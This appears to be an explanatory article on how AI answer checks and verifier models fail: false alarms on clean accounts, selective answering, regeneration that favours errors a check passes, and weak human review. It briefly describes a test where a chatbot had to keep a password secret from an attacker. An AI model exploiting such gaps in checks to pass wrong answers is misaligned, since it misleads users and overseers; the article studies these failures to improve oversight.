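| Program with 15 rules | 51.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |

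Nine of the fourteen runs flagged at least 95% of the clean accounts, and seven of those flagged everything they were given. As in the SQLens tests, flagging everything produces a high F1 score. Those seven runs score 74%, compared with 68% for the 15-rule program. On the full collection, flagging everything would be right 97.8% of the time, because that share of the accounts contains an error.

### Why clean accounts looked wrong

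The models mostly did the arithmetic correctly. One item on the checklist in their prompt was to check whether cash, money owed by customers and inventory add up to total current assets. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 correctly added these to get $18.2 billion, but reported an error because the stated total was $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in items such as prepaid expenses, which the simplified accounts didn't list. Panda reviewed GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that 39 were real differences of this harmless kind. A calculator wouldn't help, because it would confirm the same difference.

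The same problem could easily occur with the shop's data. Suppose an order's amount includes any delivery charge, but the items table doesn't record that charge. A reviewer told to check that item prices add up to the order's amount would then flag every order with a delivery charge.

It is unclear how much of the result comes from the checklist. Panda wrote but did not test another version of the prompt, which tells the model not to assume that the visible items make up the whole total. MiniMax M2.5 also flagged everything under two prompts without a checklist, so the checklist can't be the only cause for that model. The figures are good evidence that this prompt works badly for most models, but weaker evidence of what the models could do with a better one.

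Claude Sonnet 4's perfect run was partly due to the way Panda planted the errors. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. Claude sometimes cited them in its explanations. When Panda rounded the planted figures to whole millions, Claude's recall fell from 100% to 79%, still with no false alarms. Qwen3 235B's recall fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66.1%.

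Claude raised no false alarms on the 43 clean sets, but with so few sets, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends up to 8.2%. At that rate and 79% recall, a check of 1,000 accounts with 20 errors would find about 16 of the errors and raise about 80 false alarms. Two newer Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, flagged everything, though they ran through a different tool with its default settings, which may have contributed. A company that changes its model or settings therefore has to test the check again.

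Programs that models write to check answers can fail in the same way. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested such programs on answers already known to be right or wrong. Programs that rejected every answer to their task produced 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections. In a newer batch with an Astra model, about a third of the 222 programs rejected everything, and they produced at least 93% of the false rejections. Running a new check on a few answers known to be right will easily expose this fault, and the same test would have exposed seven of Panda's runs within minutes.

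### Four responses to a flag

Once a check has flagged an answer, the system can generate a new one, withhold the answer, show the user the disagreement or refer the case to a person. Here is what happens to the 1,000 answers from the first example, with 100 wrong at the start:

| Response | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flags | 900 | 100 | 0 |
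| Withhold flagged answers | 810 | 30 | 160 |
| Regenerate up to twice, if errors vary | 960 | 36 | 4 |
| Regenerate up to twice, if errors repeat | 899 | 66 | 35 |
| Refer to a person who corrects 80% of the errors | 956 | 44 | 0 |

The last row is based on the optimistic assumption that the person never changes a right answer. In the two rows on regeneration, each check is independent of the previous ones, so the same answer can fail one check and pass the next. The table leaves out the option of showing the disagreement to the user because its effect depends on what the user does next.

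### Answering only some of the questions

Withholding doubtful answers is called selective answering. A system that does this needs two measurements, the share of questions it answers and the share of those answers that are wrong. Most checks have a threshold that trades one against the other. Suppose the check in the example has three settings, and compare them by giving each right answer a value of 1, each withheld answer 0, and each wrong answer a cost:

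| Setting (recall / false-alarm rate) | Answered | Wrong among those | Value if an error costs 1 | If it costs 4 | If it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,000 | 10.0% | 800 | 500 | −1,100 |
| Lenient (40% / 3%) | 933 | 6.4% | **813** | 633 | −327 |
| Medium (70% / 10%) | 840 | 3.6% | 780 | **690** | 210 |
| Strict (90% / 35%) | 595 | 1.7% | 575 | 545 | **385** |

Bold marks the best setting for each error penalty. The lenient setting may suit a casual question in a team meeting, while the strict one may be right for a figure in the annual accounts, even though it withholds 315 right answers to stop 90 wrong ones. In general, if the penalty for an error is *c* times the value of a right answer, the system should answer only when the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c), which is 80% for *c* = 4.

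The rule works only if the system's estimate of that chance is accurate. If the score barely separates right answers from wrong ones, as with agreement among GPT-4o-mini's SQL queries, the system has to withhold nearly everything to reach a low error rate. The calculation also leaves out any harm from withholding an answer, but a manager who gets no figure may guess. The system tends to withhold answers to hard questions, so the people who most need help get the fewest answers.

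### Why regeneration favours errors the check can't see

Generating answers until one passes looks like the best response in the table when errors vary. The calculation behind that row uses a formula from Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. With *a* as the chance that an attempt is right, an attempt passes the check with probability

s = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)(1 − r),

and after at most *N* attempts the chance of having delivered a right answer is

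[a(1 − q) / s] × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

More attempts bring the second factor, the chance that some answer has passed, closer to 1. They don't change the first factor, the share of passing answers that are right, which is the same as in the formula for verifier gain. That share is 96.4% in the example, so accuracy can't exceed 96.4% however many attempts the system makes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made the same point in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* about programs that a system regenerates until they pass a set of tests.

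The formula applies to one question, or to many that are equally hard, but real questions vary widely in difficulty. According to Iyengar, Llama 3 8B was right in 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one right solution for 96% of them. The measured success rates on individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

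This changes what a pass means. Here is the earlier case of a model that always repeats its errors, now with 900 questions right and 100 wrong:

| Approved on | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 810 | 30 | 4% |
| Second attempt | 81 | 21 | 21% |
| Third attempt | 8 | 15 | 64% |

By the third attempt, most of the remaining questions are ones the model can't answer, so most approvals are mistakes. A user who sees only the final answer and a green tick can't tell that it took three tries. Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on programming tasks, applying a penalty for each wrong program that passed. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. When the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero.

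Regeneration also changes which errors come out. Each draft's chance of reaching the user is proportional to how often the model writes it times how often the check approves it. Here are invented rates for the shop's March sales, with one check and with panels whose members must all approve:

| Draft | Model writes it | Each check approves it | Delivered, one check | Delivered, ten checks | Delivered, thirty checks |
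|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50% | 90% | 70% | 59% | 33% |
| 490 | 20% | 95% | 30% | 41% | 67% |
| Blank | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The single check lowers the share of wrong results from 50% to 30%. But the wrong total of 490 becomes more common, rising from 20% of the drafts to 30% of the delivered answers. The system now delivers this believable total in place of some blanks, which anyone would have noticed. Adding checks makes this worse, because the faulty query is slightly more likely than the correct one to pass each check.

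It is therefore crucial whether checks approve wrong answers more often than right ones. Watts and Sokol's *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* proves that if some good answer has a higher approval rate than every bad one, regeneration can make failures as rare as desired, while the computation needed grows slowly. They tested the method with six checks and required at least four to approve.

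In the first test, GPT-4o-mini answered a mathematics problem and then faced a scripted user who insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave a wrong answer 62% of the time. With regeneration, 15.6% of the delivered answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of a single answer. In the second test, a customer service bot running on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had to keep a password secret from an attacker. The failure rate fell from 22% to 3.2%, and only one of the 137 rejected replies had been acceptable.

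These are large improvements, but each test used a single problem, and the favourable condition held in both. The forecasts of much lower failure rates depend heavily on how approval rates vary among bad answers. Watts and Sokol estimate that, if all bad answers have the same approval rate, the system could reduce wrong answers to the mathematics problem to one in a trillion for about 50 times the cost of one answer. When they allowed some bad answers to pass more easily than others, the estimate rose to about 109 times. Both estimates extrapolate from 100 or fewer sample answers, which could easily miss a rare mistake that most checks would approve.

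Such mistakes are common in some tasks. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight judge models accepted a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems. Taking a majority vote among repeated judgments makes the accepted answers less reliable whenever it raises the approval rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. For example, this happens if the vote raises approval from 90% to 95% for right answers and from 30% to 35% for wrong ones. The judges met this condition on those mathematics problems but not on the science questions in GPQA.

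It can still be reasonable for a system to regenerate a flagged answer if it stops after one or two retries, records how many it used, and withholds the answer if it is still flagged. The best limit varies by task. Iyengar estimates it from a small set of questions with known answers. This method came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

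### Showing the disagreement

If one query returns 250 and another returns 490, the system can give the user both figures, preferably with the reason they differ: "The second figure counts an order once for each item in it." Someone who runs the shop can then tell immediately which figure is correct.

*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people in which advice labelled as coming from AI lowered their confidence in their own judgment when it disagreed with them. The drop was larger among those who rejected the advice. Lower confidence is appropriate when a figure is doubtful, but if most flags are false alarms, showing people the disagreement will make them doubt correct figures.

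### Whether people catch what reaches them

Referring flagged answers to a human reviewer assumes that the reviewer will do better than the check. In the example, a reviewer who corrects 80% of the errors they receive leaves 44 wrong answers in 1,000, and one who corrects half leaves 65. Both totals include the 30 errors that the check passed, which the reviewer never sees. When only 20 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the reviewer sees seven right answers for every wrong one, and may well start approving answers without looking closely.

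In November, *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reported the results of a survey of UK business leaders by the research firm GWI. AI is an everyday tool for 81% of them, and 56% said they had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Reported consequences include delayed decisions (36%), customer complaints (35%) and financial losses (26%). Some leaders now use one AI to check the facts in another's output. These figures are self-reported, and the 56% includes only mistakes that somebody discovered, so the true figure could be higher. It also covers all kinds of insight, not just totals from a database.

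Many people don't check every AI output. *UK marketers fail to check AI outputs, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 27% of 75 senior marketing leaders always review AI output before using it, while 12% rarely or almost never do. But thorough checking takes time, and in a survey of 1,000 UK decision-makers commissioned by the company UnlikelyAI, time spent checking and redoing work cancelled much of the expected benefit (Onrec, *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster*).

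Errors also get past people whose jobs require careful work with figures. More than six in ten financial professionals believe that an AI error has reached a client, according to Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*. Gaetano (2026), in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, reports firmer evidence than belief. In that survey, 26% of executives said that internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company, so any earlier review had missed them. None of these surveys measures the share of referred errors that a reviewer catches, which is the figure people need most.

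There are reasons to doubt that it is close to 100%. The people who wrote BIRD's reference queries made many of the same mistakes as models, and in Yin's small medical experiment a human reviewer approved a diagnosis that the evidence didn't support. A reviewer who only reads a tidy query and a believable total is much like a verifier model, so it is safer to redo the calculation. An auditor writing in Internal Auditor compares several AI tools on some tasks but personally verifies any number used in a decision or report.

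A company can measure its own catch rate by adding answers with known errors to the cases it refers, much as Panda did with company accounts, and removing them before anyone acts on them. It needs a fair number of these planted errors, because a reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 has a measured rate of 80% but a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 92%. Some should be like the 490, since a reviewer who catches every blank may still approve every faulty join.
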